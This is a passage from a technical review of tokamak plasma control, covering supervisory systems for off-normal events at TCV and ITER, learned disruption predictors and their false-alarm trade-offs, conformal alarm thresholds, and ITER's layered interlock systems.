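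During the discharge, the remedy is to monitor the plasma's state. In the DIII-D case, a monitor could have tracked the gap between the plasma and the wall and returned control to the conventional shape loop when the gap became too small. This handover works only if the conventional loop is running and ready and the plasma is still within its recoverable set. If the plasma has already left that set, the remaining options are to change the plan for the rest of the discharge, as supervisors for off-normal events do, or to end the discharge.

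## TCV and ITER supervisors for off-normal events

A supervisor for off-normal events sits above the individual plasma controllers. It sets the control system's goals, such as holding a target pressure, suppressing an instability or ending the discharge, and ranks them when they compete for the same equipment. It does not compute coil voltages or heating powers itself. On today's tokamaks, people mostly set and rank the goals between discharges, because a discharge is too complex and too fast for them to steer, as *Dynamic pulse scheduling in ASDEX Upgrade* explains for a tokamak in Germany.

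Walker, De Vries and colleagues, in *Introduction to Tokamak Plasma Control*, describe how engineers used to add fault responses one at a time. In the simplest systems, every fault had the same response: switch off heating and fuel, and ramp down the plasma current. This wasted discharges that a milder response could have saved. As engineers added special cases without an overall plan, the logic grew until some of its responses made no sense.

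### Finite-state machines

TCV's supervisor uses a simplified description of the plasma. The control system estimates continuous quantities, such as density and the size of any instability, and finite-state machines convert them into a few discrete states. Each machine is always in exactly one of a fixed list of states, and rules determine its next state from its present state and the latest measurements.

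In *Real-time plasma state monitoring and supervisory control on TCV*, Blanken, Felici and colleagues use a state machine to track how fast a tearing mode's magnetic islands rotate. It has three states: fast, slow and locked. A locked mode has stopped rotating, which often precedes a disruption. To use invented figures, the state might change from fast to slow when the rotation drops below 3 kHz, and back to fast only when it rises above 3.5 kHz. A reading of 3.2 kHz would then count as fast if the mode is slowing down, but as slow if it is speeding up again. The same hysteresis keeps a Simplex design from switching back and forth.

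Many small machines like this can run side by side. Blanken and colleagues list sixteen kinds, including ones for plasma current, vertical position, density and radiation, and say the list is incomplete.

### How SAMONE selects a scenario

SAMONE (Supervisory control and Actuator Management with Off-Normal Events) is TCV's supervisor. In *Integrated real-time supervisory management for off-normal-event handling and feedback control*, Vu, Felici and colleagues (2020) describe how it uses discrete states to choose its actions. For each off-normal event, one finite-state machine assigns a danger level (none, low, medium, high or extreme), and another converts that into a reaction level from 0 to 4.

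The conversion differs between events. Vu and colleagues give the example of two tearing modes, labelled 2/1 and 4/3 after the shapes of their islands. The 4/3 mode only reduces the number of fusion reactions, so its reaction level never exceeds 1, however large the mode grows. The 2/1 mode can trigger a disruption, so its reaction level can reach 4.

A table then maps the reaction levels of all active events to a scenario, which is a prepared list of control tasks.

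| Reaction level | Scenario | Tasks in the 2/1 example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Normal | Control the pressure or apply preset heating |
| 1 | Recovery | Continue the normal tasks and stabilise the mode |
| 2 | Backup | Stabilise the mode, with a new target for pressure or heating |
| 3 | Soft shutdown | Ramp the plasma down under control |
| 4 | Disruption mitigation | Limit the damage from a disruption |

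SAMONE selects the backup scenario if the 2/1 mode is at medium danger and the 4/3 mode needs no reaction. It selects mitigation if the 2/1 mode reaches extreme danger, even if the 4/3 mode requires only recovery. Levels 3 and 4 are irreversible, so an improved reading cannot cancel a shutdown in progress.

Some events matter mainly in combination. A locked mode with a low danger level becomes serious if the plasma is also radiating more power. SAMONE treats such a combination as a separate event with its own danger level. This keeps the rules simple, but someone has to anticipate each combination.

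Operators can change the thresholds and task lists between discharges, so the same software can serve different experiments and, in principle, different tokamaks. However, a badly chosen threshold can make a response useless even if the software has no fault.

### Task priorities and actuator sharing

Each task has a priority between 0 and 1, which can change with the state of the plasma. In a simulation by Blanken and colleagues, stabilising a large, slowly rotating 3/2 mode has a priority of 0.95, stabilising a small, fast 2/1 mode has 0.7, and controlling the pressure has 0.6. The 3/2 mode is more urgent here, although the 2/1 mode is normally more important to suppress.

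An actuator manager assigns heating equipment to tasks based on their priorities, the power each controller has requested and the equipment available. A controller can use only the equipment it is assigned. In *Control integration*, a lecture at an ITER summer school, Felici (2022) shows how this worked at TCV with two 0.5-megawatt microwave launchers. When a 2/1 mode appeared, the stabilising task requested 0.5 megawatts and received one launcher. The pressure task requested 1 megawatt but had lower priority, so it received only the other launcher. Once the mode had gone, the pressure task received both.

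This resolves conflicts better than PACMAN's present rule of sending neither command, because the more urgent task still gets its power. But a correct allocation does not guarantee that the task succeeds. In another TCV discharge, a 2/1 mode appeared at 1.3 seconds. The system gave the stabilising task full use of one launcher and added another at 1.8 seconds, as Blanken and colleagues had programmed it to do, but the mode was still there when the discharge ended.

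Pajares, Wehner and colleagues, in *Advanced control in DIII-D*, tested an actuator manager on a simulated equipment failure during a real discharge. They made one particle beam unavailable for three-quarters of a second, and the manager replaced it with microwave power. The microwaves reached their maximum power, so the plasma recovered only part of the energy it had lost. Earlier in the discharge, control of the current inside the plasma had worsened when the manager replaced some beam power with microwaves, probably because its model overestimated what the microwaves could do. An actuator manager, like a safety filter, therefore needs a reasonably accurate plant model.

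### The density-limit experiments

A denser plasma produces more of the collisions that fusion needs, but too much density causes a disruption. At TCV, Vu and colleagues pushed a plasma towards this limit by adding gas at an increasing rate. The control system tracked the density near the plasma's edge and a measure of how well the plasma held its heat. From these it calculated the plasma's distance to a boundary beyond which earlier plasmas had disrupted.

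The experiment had three thresholds for the distance to the boundary. The discharge began with 0.65 megawatts of beam heating and a fast increase in gas flow. Below the first threshold, SAMONE stayed in the normal scenario but activated tasks that slowed the increase in gas flow and added heating as the distance shrank. At the second, it switched to recovery, which held the gas flow constant and requested the maximum heating of 1.3 megawatts. The third would have started a soft shutdown, but the plasma disrupted before reaching it.

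The supervisor detected the approach and changed scenario as programmed, but did not prevent the disruption. Vu and colleagues had placed the second threshold on the disruption boundary itself and the third well beyond it to study the limit. In their published paper, they explain this choice and say they had not yet worked out a good value for the third threshold. In a preprint, they had written only that the discharge "unfortunately" disrupted first. The discharge is good evidence that the switching logic worked, but not that SAMONE can avoid a density-limit disruption.

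SAMONE also monitored the heating beam, which could deliver only 1.3 megajoules in total. Reaching 95% of that amount would have triggered a soft shutdown, and at full power the beam would reach that threshold in just under a second. The recovery scenario depends on the beam and uses up its energy allowance, so this limit is as important to the supervisor as the state of the plasma.

That limit took effect in a later example. *Integrated plasma state reconstruction, off-normal event handling and control* (Felici, Blanken and colleagues, 2021) describes a TCV discharge in which the supervisor first adjusted its control actions, then switched to recovery and ramped down the gas. The density danger rose to high, but the settings kept the discharge in recovery until an actuator neared its limit and the supervisor triggered a soft shutdown. This is stronger evidence than the earlier discharge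 because the supervisor went through the whole sequence, although one example cannot show how reliably it would do so.

The calculated distance to the boundary is only as accurate as the density measurement. TCV measures density with lasers, and the signal can make sudden false jumps. *Applications of a novel model-based real-time observer for electron density profile control* (2026) reports a TCV discharge in which software combined the measurements with a model of the plasma to reconstruct the faulty signals in real time. Without such a correction, a false jump could trigger an unnecessary recovery or hide a real approach to the limit.

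The method has also worked on other machines. In *H-Mode density limit disruption avoidance in ASDEX Upgrade, TCV and JET*, Sieglin, Maraschek and colleagues (2025) used equivalent detection methods on all three tokamaks. The warning signs developed in a similar way but more slowly on larger machines, so ITER should have more time to respond than TCV.

### ITER's exception handling

ITER's designers define an event as an unusual occurrence that may matter for control, and an exception as an event that requires the control system to change its method. *Design of the ITER Plasma Control System for Disruption Prevention and Mitigation* (Humphreys, Ambrosino and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that detects events, filters out those that currently require no change, ranks simultaneous exceptions, and selects a response.

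Raupp, Pautasso and colleagues (2017), in *Preliminary exception handling analysis for the ITER plasma control system*, found that three kinds of response covered every case they studied. The mildest response changes the behaviour of a single control function, for example by switching a density controller to another sensor. A larger response changes how controllers are connected, perhaps so that a different controller and heating system take over from a failed one. The most drastic response changes the goal of the discharge, for example from producing fusion power to shutting down safely.

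The continuous-control layer makes changes within a single function locally. The supervision layer centrally handles changes of goal and responses that need several functions to act together. Local handling spares the central supervisor from dealing with every bad sensor, but a local function may lack information about what the rest of the plasma needs. Blanken and colleagues give the example of a tearing mode that the system can suppress only by temporarily lowering the pressure, which a pressure controller acting alone would counteract. They chose a central supervisor for TCV for this reason.

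The 2020 design slides include a finite-state machine for vertical stability. The machine uses a margin that indicates how far the plasma can drift before the coils can no longer pull it back. In Simplex terms, this margin measures the distance to the edge of the recoverable set.

| State | Trigger | Intended warning time | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted warning | A forecast puts the margin below the warning level | More than 4 seconds | Give more weight to making the plasma less tall |
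| Warning | The margin is below the warning level | More than 2 seconds before the alarm | Override the normal shape goals |
| Alarm | The margin is below the alarm level | More than 2 seconds before control is lost | Override most other goals and prepare for loss of control |
| Termination | The plasma's position or speed is out of range | None | End the discharge and request emergency mitigation |

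The discharge returns to normal control if the margin recovers enough. The slides present parts of the design as personal views, so the times are better read as aims than as settled requirements. The times also depend on forecasts, so the system has to simulate the plasma faster than it evolves.

The hardest part is the number of possible exceptions. ITER will have hundreds of input signals and dozens of actuators and control settings, and the right response to a fault depends on the state of the plasma when it occurs. Walker and colleagues recommend ranking faults by multiplying scores for likelihood, severity and difficulty of detection. With invented scores out of ten, a common but obvious sensor fault might get 8 × 3 × 2 = 48, and a rare, destructive and hard-to-detect one 2 × 9 × 8 = 144. The system can then leave out faults that do little harm if they aren't handled in real time.

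Ranking does not remove every conflict. The response to one fault may turn off an actuator needed to respond to a later, more serious fault, and restarting it takes time. Walker and colleagues say this problem needs more research. They also suggest intermediate goals, such as first bringing the plasma to a more stable state from which several prepared shutdowns are possible. Engineers can then reuse tested steps instead of writing a complete sequence for each fault. JET's exception handling came to follow this pattern as its engineers extended it.

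### The state of ITER's design and plans for reactors

By 2020, the exception handling for ITER's first, short plasmas had reached a final design review. In 2025, Sieglin and colleagues concluded in the abstract of *H-Mode density limit disruption avoidance in ASDEX Upgrade, TCV and JET* that ITER's planned control system could run every disruption-avoidance scheme they had tested. This is encouraging for the architecture, but the individual detectors, thresholds and responses still need validation. Felici makes the same point in the 2022 lecture.

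There will be little time to test exception handling on the machine itself. *Burn and density control in uncertain tokamak models with prescribed error bounds* (2026) states that ITER must reach high control performance within roughly 1,200 commissioning discharges. Testing 200 exceptions in six discharges each would use all of them. Most of the testing will therefore have to take place in simulators, and ITER's simulation software includes a component that injects artificial events. ITER also requires every control algorithm to be based on a model suitable for control design. A controller trained in such a model might meet this requirement, but one trained only on past discharges would have difficulty doing so.

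For power plants, Pajares and colleagues propose adding a reference governor, which changes an operator's target before it reaches the controller. In a simulation of DIII-D, the operator's target for the plasma's height-to-width ratio rose steadily from 1.75 to 1.85. The governor predicted that vertical drift would become too fast and held the target at about 1.8. It resembles a safety filter, but adjusts the target rather than the controller's command.

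Felici expects a power plant reactor, unlike today's research machines, to run a single scenario with fewer sensors and actuators. A single scenario should reduce the number of cases the supervisor has to cover, but the supervisor will have less spare equipment to reassign when something fails.

### Off-normal response at DIII-D, KSTAR and EAST

DIII-D, South Korea's KSTAR and China's EAST use a related system called Off-Normal Fault Response. It also relies on finite-state machines, but according to Blanken and colleagues, it links particular measurements directly to particular responses and actuators, so engineers have to edit the control code to change a trigger. Vu and colleagues add that in the system's early form, a simple threshold on one event could lead only to a soft shutdown or mitigation.

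TCV's separation of events, scenarios and tasks should make changes easier and allow milder responses. However, these descriptions of the other system come from TCV's own developers and concern a 2018 version. A direct link also has an advantage for a protective function, because it has fewer steps where a setting can be wrong.

### Learned controllers under these supervisors

Engineers built these supervisors for conventional controllers, such as the PID controller that regulates pressure in SAMONE's tearing-mode example. But much of the design would work with learned controllers, because the supervisor evaluates the state of the plasma and the actuators, whatever kind of controller issues the commands. Blanken and colleagues also made it possible to swap in a different controller for the same task without changing the supervisor's rules.

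The actuator manager would also restrict a learned controller. If the manager assigned it one 0.5-megawatt launcher, a faulty request for 10 megawatts would still produce at most 0.5. Unlike a fixed clamp, this limit changes with the plasma and the needs of other tasks. Training should include such changes, or the controller will encounter many more limits it is unprepared for, as Seo and colleagues' controller did with a power limit at DIII-D.

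Timing is a more serious problem, because the supervisor may detect a bad controller only after the plasma has deteriorated. Blanken and colleagues accept a delay of about 10 milliseconds between an event and the supervisor's decision, mostly because they smooth noisy signals. Vertical drift at TCV can develop faster than that, so this supervisor could not save the plasma if a learned magnetic controller failed during fast drift. It is much more likely to succeed with density or pressure, which change more slowly.

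One way to detect a bad controller earlier is to treat control error as an event. Blanken and colleagues include the difference between measured and target density in their list, and suggest that a large difference could mean a controller is outside the conditions it was designed for. This would work equally well for a learned controller that follows a target, but not for one trained only to raise the pressure as far as is safe, because that controller has no target to compare with the result.

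The response would also need to change, because SAMONE's backup scenario may lower the pressure target but leave the same controller in charge, which does not help if that controller is the problem. Engineers should add a scenario that gives the task to a conventional controller. ITER's option of changing how controllers are connected would allow this. TCV can already run a controller in the background while it commands no actuators, so the conventional controller could be ready when the supervisor switches to it.

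The supervisor can respond only to events that someone has listed and that its sensors can detect. In one TCV discharge, a mode repeatedly locked and unlocked within 0.4 seconds, too quickly for the real-time analysis to follow, and the plasma later disrupted. Blanken and colleagues also warn that large sets of hand-written rules can trap the system in a state from which it can't return to a desired one, and they suggest formal design methods that rule this out. Those methods could prove that the rules are consistent, but not that the list of events is complete. A complete list is harder to write for a learned controller, because it may drive the plasma into conditions that no conventional controller has produced.

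Monitoring at TCV is becoming partly learned. In *Overview of the TCV digital real-time plasma control system and its applications*, Galperti, Carnevale and colleagues (2024) report that an upgraded control system now runs the supervisor and event monitor, together with neural networks that analyse the plasma. Felici describes one network that identifies whether the plasma is in its high-confinement state. If a learned controller and the supervisor relied on the same network, both would be vulnerable to a common-cause failure.

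## Disruption predictors as learned alarms

The supervisors at TCV and ITER respond to events that engineers have listed in advance. Disruptions have too many causes for a complete list, so several tokamaks also run a learned monitor, a model trained on past discharges to estimate how likely the plasma is to disrupt soon. Its alarm can start a gentle shutdown or trigger an emergency injection of gas or ice.

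### Damage and mitigation

A typical disruption has two phases. In the first, the thermal quench, the plasma loses its heat within about a millisecond. In the second, the plasma's current collapses because the cooled plasma conducts electricity badly. Pautasso, de Vries and colleagues expect this collapse to take at least 35 milliseconds in ITER without mitigation (*The ITER disruption mitigation trigger*). The heat can melt parts of the wall, and the collapsing current produces large forces in the surrounding metal. The collapse can also accelerate some electrons to nearly the speed of light, and a beam of these runaway electrons can damage the wall where it hits.

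*Runaway electron generation in ITER mitigated disruptions with improved physics models* (2026) gives the limits for a disruption at ITER's full current of 15 million amperes. The current must decay over 50 to 150 milliseconds, and runaway electrons may carry no more than about 150,000 amperes, depending on how widely they spread over the wall.

Mitigation replaces the uncontrolled loss of energy in a disruption with a more even one, but it does not prevent the disruption. ITER will freeze hydrogen and neon into pellets the size of wine corks and shatter them against an inclined surface so that the fragments enter the plasma (ITER's *Disruption mitigation*). The neon turns the plasma's stored energy into radiation, which spreads over the whole wall, and the hydrogen raises the density, which makes runaway electrons less likely. At the highest currents, the system must cut heat loads by at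 least 90% and forces on the vessel by a factor of two to three, according to *Modelling of shattered pellet injection experiments on the ASDEX Upgrade tokamak* (2025).

*ITER Disruption Mitigation System Design and Application Strategy* (Jachmich, Lehnen and colleagues, 2025) describes 27 pellet injectors that can deliver their material within about 17 milliseconds of a trigger. Researchers testing predictors with ITER in mind usually require 40 milliseconds of warning. A controlled ramp-down needs much more warning, so an alarm can come early enough to inject the pellets but too late to avoid the disruption.

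### The random forest at DIII-D

*Initial Results of a Machine Learning-based Real Time Disruption Predictor on DIII-D*, by Rea, Erickson and colleagues, describes a predictor trained on more than 10,000 discharges. They labelled the last 350 milliseconds before each disruption as dangerous and everything else as safe. Each example had nine quantities that the control system can calculate in real time, including density as a fraction of a known limit, a magnetic signal of locked modes, and the gap between the actual and programmed current.

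The model is a random forest, a collection of 500 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a label of safe or dangerous. For example, a tree might first test whether the density is above 80% of the limit and, if it is, whether the locked-mode signal exceeds some value. The training program builds each tree from a different random sample of the data and chooses the tests that best separate the two labels. The output, called disruptivity, is roughly the share of trees that give the label dangerous, so 310 trees out of 500 would give 62%.

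Rea and colleagues translated the forest into the control system's programming language, where each prediction took 250 to 300 microseconds. In one discharge, more than 150 milliseconds before the plasma disrupted, the disruptivity rose from 10–20% to over 60%.

With a forest, engineers can also divide each prediction among its inputs. In an invented example, a disruptivity of 62% consists of a baseline of 20 points, plus 25 from the locked-mode signal, 12 from the density and 5 from everything else. A supervisor could use this breakdown to choose a response, such as reducing the gas when density contributes most.

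Over almost four months of operation, fewer than 6% of normal discharges triggered an alarm. *A real-time machine learning-based disruption predictor in DIII-D* (2019) reports less favourable results from a fuller assessment of more than 900 discharges. The random forest could catch almost all disruptions a few hundred milliseconds ahead only by raising many false alarms, and it fell short of ITER's requirement to catch more than 95%. A relatively high share of the false alarms came in the first half second after the plasma current levelled off. Ignoring the predictor during that time would remove them but leave the plasma without a learned alarm.

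The fixed 350-millisecond label is crude because some plasmas become unstable much earlier and others much later. *Disruption Prevention Via Interpretable Data-Driven Algorithms On DIII-D And EAST* (Rea, Montes and colleagues, 2021) describes the second version, for which the team marked by hand when the plasma became unstable in more than 300 discharges. The team also connected the alarm to DIII-D's Off-Normal Fault Response, where it triggered early shutdowns, gas injection and microwave heating.

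A version for EAST caught about 92% of disruptions, with false alarms in about 10% of normal discharges and an average warning of more than a second. It was trained on about 400 high-density disruptions and 400 normal discharges, and Rea and colleagues tested it under similar conditions, so these figures apply to one kind of disruption. *Applications of Deep Learning to Nuclear Fusion Research* (2018) reports that APODIS, a predictor at JET, a large tokamak in Britain, had caught 85% of disruptions with 2.5% false alarms and an average warning of 350 milliseconds.

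### Results from 2026

The most complete recent system is at EXL-50U, a compact tokamak run by the Chinese company ENN. In *A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained and validated a neural network on 802 discharges, 537 of which disrupted. Every millisecond, the network reads the last 20 milliseconds of eight signals and estimates the probability of a disruption. The chain from measurement to command almost always takes less than a millisecond.

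Zhou and colleagues then tested the predictor on 160 later discharges. It caught 42 of 51 disruptions (82.4%) at least 15 milliseconds ahead and raised false alarms in 18 of 109 normal discharges (16.5%). In a separate discharge, they triggered the gas injector, and the plasma current began to collapse about 13 milliseconds later. They estimated that the thermal quench came about 5 milliseconds after the trigger, but this timing is rough because they measured the temperature only every 20 milliseconds.

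When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the earlier discharges and tested the network on random fifths of them, it raised false alarms in only 7.2% of normal discharges. Shuffling makes the test easier because it puts discharges from the same weeks into both the training and the test data. Operators use a predictor only on later discharges, so the 16.5% false-alarm rate is the relevant one for planning.

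In *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms*, Koshizuka and Yaguchi (2026) compared seven methods on recorded data from DIII-D, EAST and Alcator C-Mod, a former tokamak at MIT. The databases hold 8,608, 14,347 and 4,510 discharges, of which 15 to 31% disrupted. An alarm counted only if it came at least 40 milliseconds before the disruption. They set each model's threshold so that about 1% of normal discharges in a calibration set would cross it.

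Koshizuka and Yaguchi scored the alarms with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model catches most disruptions in time and most of its alarms are right. The best average scores were 0.78 on EAST, 0.38 on DIII-D and 0.31 on C-Mod. The DIII-D scores varied widely, at 0.10, 0.44 and 0.61, even though the three training runs used the same network and data and differed only in their random starting point.

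All three networks ranked dangerous discharges above safe ones fairly well, so much of the problem was where the threshold was set. The DIII-D calibration set had 664 normal discharges, and 1% of that is about seven, so a few unusual discharges can move the threshold a long way. Engineers who install such a predictor should train it several times and report the worst result as well as the average.

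Longer warnings were also much harder to get. When alarms had to come at least 300 milliseconds before the disruption, the area under the precision-recall curve (where 1 is perfect) was at most 0.50 on every machine. On this evidence, learned alarms are better suited to firing pellets than to starting a gentle ramp-down.

### False alarms and the threshold

In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 discharges disrupt. A predictor catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other 900. That gives 95 true alarms and 45 false ones, so about a third of the shutdowns are needless. A lower alarm threshold catches more disruptions and usually gives earlier warnings, but also causes more false alarms.

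| Threshold | Disruptions caught | Disruptions missed | False alarms | Needless share of shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (85% caught, 1% false) | 85 | 15 | 9 | 10% |
| Middle (95% caught, 5% false) | 95 | 5 | 45 | 32% |
| Low (99% caught, 15% false) | 99 | 1 | 135 | 58% |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches ten more disruptions but adds 36 false alarms. This is worthwhile if the damage that mitigation prevents in one disruption is worse than 3.6 needless shutdowns. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches only four more disruptions and adds 90 false alarms, so the damage prevented would have to be worse than 22 needless shutdowns. Operators of a small research tokamak might choose the high threshold and ITER's operators the low one, even with the same predictor.

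Each false alarm on ITER triggers a deliberate disruption of a healthy plasma, and the injectors may then need up to 30 minutes to freeze new pellets.

The share of needless shutdowns also depends on how often the plasma disrupts. In a lecture in *AI & ML in Fusion*, Rea (2023) gave 1% as the highest disruption rate that next-generation machines can accept at full performance. At that rate, 1,000 discharges would include 10 disruptions, and the middle threshold would give about 10 true alarms and 50 false ones, so five shutdowns in six would be needless. Better plasma control therefore raises the share of false alarms from the same predictor, because there are fewer disruptions to detect. For the same reason, results from test sets where a third of the discharges disrupted, as at EXL-50U, understate the share of false alarms on machines that disrupt less often. At a 10% disruption rate, almost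 two in three of the EXL-50U predictor's alarms would be false.

### Thresholds calibrated from past errors

Conformal methods replace a hand-picked threshold with one calculated from past data. Suppose engineers run a predictor on 199 normal discharges that it did not train on, note the highest disruptivity in each and sort these values. If they set the threshold at the 190th value, the chance that the next normal discharge exceeds it is at most 10 in 200, or 5%. This limit on false alarms holds for any predictor, but a poor one will miss many disruptions at that threshold. DEPLOY-RL's correction, the 451st of 500 sorted errors, uses the same reasoning.

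The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new discharge could have appeared anywhere in the sequence of old ones. A stronger heating system or a newly coated wall breaks this assumption. Shortcuts in the calculation can also weaken the guarantee. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, takes its threshold from successful runs in much the same way but omits the small-sample correction, so it describes the resulting error rate as approximate.

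An adaptive version keeps adjusting the threshold during operation. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, start from the rule

αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + γ(α − eₖ),

where α is the target error rate, αₖ is the rate used to set the threshold at step k, γ is the size of the adjustment, and eₖ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.01, an error lowers αₖ by 0.0095, which raises the threshold, and each step without an error restores 0.0005. Nineteen good steps balance one error, so the long-run error rate settles at 5% even if conditions change.

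That is an average, so errors can still cluster in a single week. The rule also responds the same way to a near miss and a catastrophe. Wu and colleagues therefore multiply eₖ by 1 + βc, where c is the severity of the violation and β sets how much severity counts.

The adaptive rule has a more basic problem with disruption alarms, because eₖ is unknown exactly when the alarm acts. Once an alarm has fired the pellets, nobody can observe whether the plasma would have disrupted without them. Operators could avoid this by running the predictor without authority to act in low-current discharges, where a disruption does little harm. The calibration on normal discharges also limits only false alarms. Limiting missed disruptions in a similar way would require a set of past disruptions from the same machine.

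### The first discharges of a new machine

A new reactor will not have that collection. Pautasso and colleagues write that learned predictors cannot work from the first day, cannot extrapolate beyond their training data, and become outdated as operation changes. Zhou and colleagues had 537 disruptions to learn from. At a disruption rate of 1%, ITER would need 53,700 discharges to collect as many.

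ITER plans to cause some disruptions deliberately. Jachmich and colleagues describe an early campaign in which staff raise the current in steps, measure the loads and track their use of a fixed disruption budget. The tungsten wall tolerates these tests at lower currents, and heat mitigation becomes mandatory only above 11 million amperes. The campaign is due to include hydrogen plasmas at the full 15 million amperes. A predictor trained on its data would still have to extrapolate to the later fusion plasmas, which will hold more energy.

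The alternative is to transfer knowledge from other machines. *Cross-tokamak Disruption Prediction based on Physics-Guided Feature Extraction and domain adaptation* (2023) tested this by transferring a model from J-TEXT, a smaller Chinese tokamak, to EAST. To imitate a new machine, the researchers used only 110 EAST discharges to put the signals on a common scale. They counted any EAST warning that came less than 30 milliseconds before the disruption as a miss, which is the right way to score a predictor meant to trigger mitigation.

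*Adaptive Anomaly Detection Disruption Prediction Starting from First Discharge on Tokamak* (2024) applied a predictor from another machine to EAST from the first discharge, with a threshold that adjusted itself as data accumulated. The predictor identified all the disruption precursors while letting most discharges run normally, which still leaves room for many false alarms. Some alarms also came too late for gas injection. The result is still the best sign so far that a predictor can be of some use on day one. However, researchers can check such a method against thousands of recorded disruptions on EAST, while ITER's operators will have to trust it without such a record.

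Rea and colleagues reused the random forest software on EAST but retrained it on EAST disruptions. The EAST version is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that a trained predictor can transfer between machines.

A physical rule may transfer to a new reactor better than a learned predictor. Pautasso and colleagues cite data from three tokamaks suggesting that the plasma disrupts when a magnetic island, usually a locked one, reaches a critical width. Engineers can use this width to derive a threshold for the magnetic signal and scale it to a larger machine. In some plasmas the signal barely rises above the noise, so the rule would miss some disruptions, but ITER could use it from the start. The rule should be the first alarm on a new reactor. A learned predictor should run alongside it without triggering any action until there is enough evidence to connect the predictor.

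### Flagging unfamiliar plasma

A predictor can produce a high-confidence prediction for a plasma unlike any in its training data. One way to detect such plasmas is with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its inputs into a few numbers and then reconstructs them. After training on normal discharges, it reconstructs similar ones accurately and tends to make larger errors on unfamiliar ones. If the usual error were 2%, for example, a jump to 15% would trigger a warning.

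*Cross-Tokamak Deployment Study of Plasma Disruption Predictors Based on Convolutional Autoencoder* (2023) used this reconstruction error directly as a disruption alarm. One version was trained only on normal discharges, and the other was also trained on the run-up to disruptions. Both could distinguish normal discharges from the run-up to disruptions, but the second did so better and raised its alarm earlier in the same discharge. Unfamiliarity alone can therefore serve as a warning when no disruption data are available, but training on real disruptions gives a better one.

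A second method has the predictor estimate its own uncertainty. *Enhancing Disruption Prediction through Bayesian Neural Network in KSTAR* (2023) did this with a Bayesian neural network, which uses a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single value. If these values lead to different predictions, the uncertainty is high. The network recognised most disruptions 65 milliseconds before the thermal quench. But the values are all learned from the same discharges, so they can all lead to the same wrong prediction, just as Google's ten cooling networks could all be wrong in the same way.

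Unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to danger, because a harmless new plasma shape can raise either flag and a dangerous but familiar-looking plasma may raise neither. Rea's lecture lists unfamiliar inputs, uncertainty estimates and the lack of common benchmarks among the field's open problems. A flag alone should therefore not fire the pellets. When one is raised, the supervisor should stop treating low disruptivity as a sign of safety, rely on physical limits and perhaps reduce the heating.

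ITER plans to use learned anomaly detection in this advisory way on its equipment. *Design and Implementation of Machine Learning-Based Anomaly Detection* (Paret, Iglesias and colleagues, 2025) describes a module of the Tokamak Systems Monitor, software that shows operators the machine's engineering condition. One algorithm runs between discharges and sorts gyrotron pulses into groups, and another uses a neural network to monitor the magnets' power supplies. The module's warnings will help operators evaluate anomalies.

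### Learned monitors compared with learned controllers

A learned monitor is easier to justify than a learned controller for three reasons. First, it outputs one number and can take only a few actions, whereas a magnetic controller sets many voltages thousands of times a second. Second, engineers can test it by replaying 10,000 old discharges and counting its errors. They can't test a controller this way because commands that differed from the recorded ones would have changed what followed. Third, no simple rule covers every cause of disruption, whereas conventional controllers for plasma shape and heating already exist.

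A further advantage of a monitor that can only add shutdowns is that missing a disruption leaves the machine no worse off than having no monitor. This holds only if nobody relaxes another safeguard or runs the plasma closer to its limits because the monitor is there.

The case against learned alarms is strongest when the controller is also learned. Engineers test the monitor on recordings of plasmas that the old controller produced, but a new controller may steer the plasma into conditions those recordings don't include. If both models learned from the same discharges, both lack data on the same conditions. The tearing-mode controller at DIII-D was trained to keep a predictor's risk estimate low, so it may also have learned to exploit that predictor's errors. Using the same predictor to monitor that controller would provide little protection, and engineers should not include in the monitor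 any network used to train the controller.

The other weak point is that a predictor can depend on the same sensor data as the controller it monitors. The DIII-D forest takes several of its inputs from the same kind of real-time plasma reconstruction that controllers use, and EXL-50U's network receives the plasma's current and position over a data link originally used for plasma control. A drifting position signal could therefore make the controller and monitor fail together, so multiplying their failure rates would overstate the protection.

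A learned alarm should therefore work alongside simpler detectors with their own sensors, and any one of them should be able to trigger mitigation. This adds false alarms, but if mitigation always required the learned alarm to trigger, any disruption it missed would go unmitigated. Pautasso and colleagues' concept for ITER takes the safer approach by letting the central interlock system fire the injectors without authorization from the plasma control system.

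## ITER's interlocks and the Buncefield explosion

ITER's central interlock system can fire the disruption injectors without permission because it is separate from the control system. *Configurable real-time emergency pulse termination system for investment protection* (Karkinsky, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes how ITER divides control and protection. Conventional control, which includes the plasma control system, runs the machine under normal conditions. A separate interlock system protects the machine from damage, which ITER calls investment protection. A central safety system protects people and handles nuclear hazards.

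A learned controller would belong to conventional control, and the interlock and safety systems above it would work as they do for any other controller.

### Slow, fast and hardwired interlocks

Local interlocks protect individual systems, such as cooling or plasma heating. Brans (2020), in *Advancing the ITER interlock system*, explains that when an event in one of these systems affects others, the central interlock system sends commands over dedicated networks to the local interlocks concerned.

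The hardware depends on how quickly an interlock must act. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are rugged industrial computers, handle functions with response times of 100 milliseconds to 1 second. They work in pairs so that one can take over from the other, and a PLC that fails goes into a known safe state. Faster functions, such as triggering disruption mitigation, use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers configure for one task. FPGAs can react within microseconds, and the central system uses two sets of FPGA hardware that check each other. The third kind of interlock is a hardwired loop that links the magnets' protective equipment without a central computer.

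ITER's target for the fast hardware is less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, or about 1,100 years. No test can demonstrate this rate directly, so engineers rely on calculation and on following IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions. This is hard even for simple logic. *Verification and Validation of ITER Interlock System Fast Architecture* reports that the team could not cover every item of the standard and that the effort was "tremendously high". Bringing a neural network to the same level would be far harder.

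### A magnet fault from sensor to shutdown

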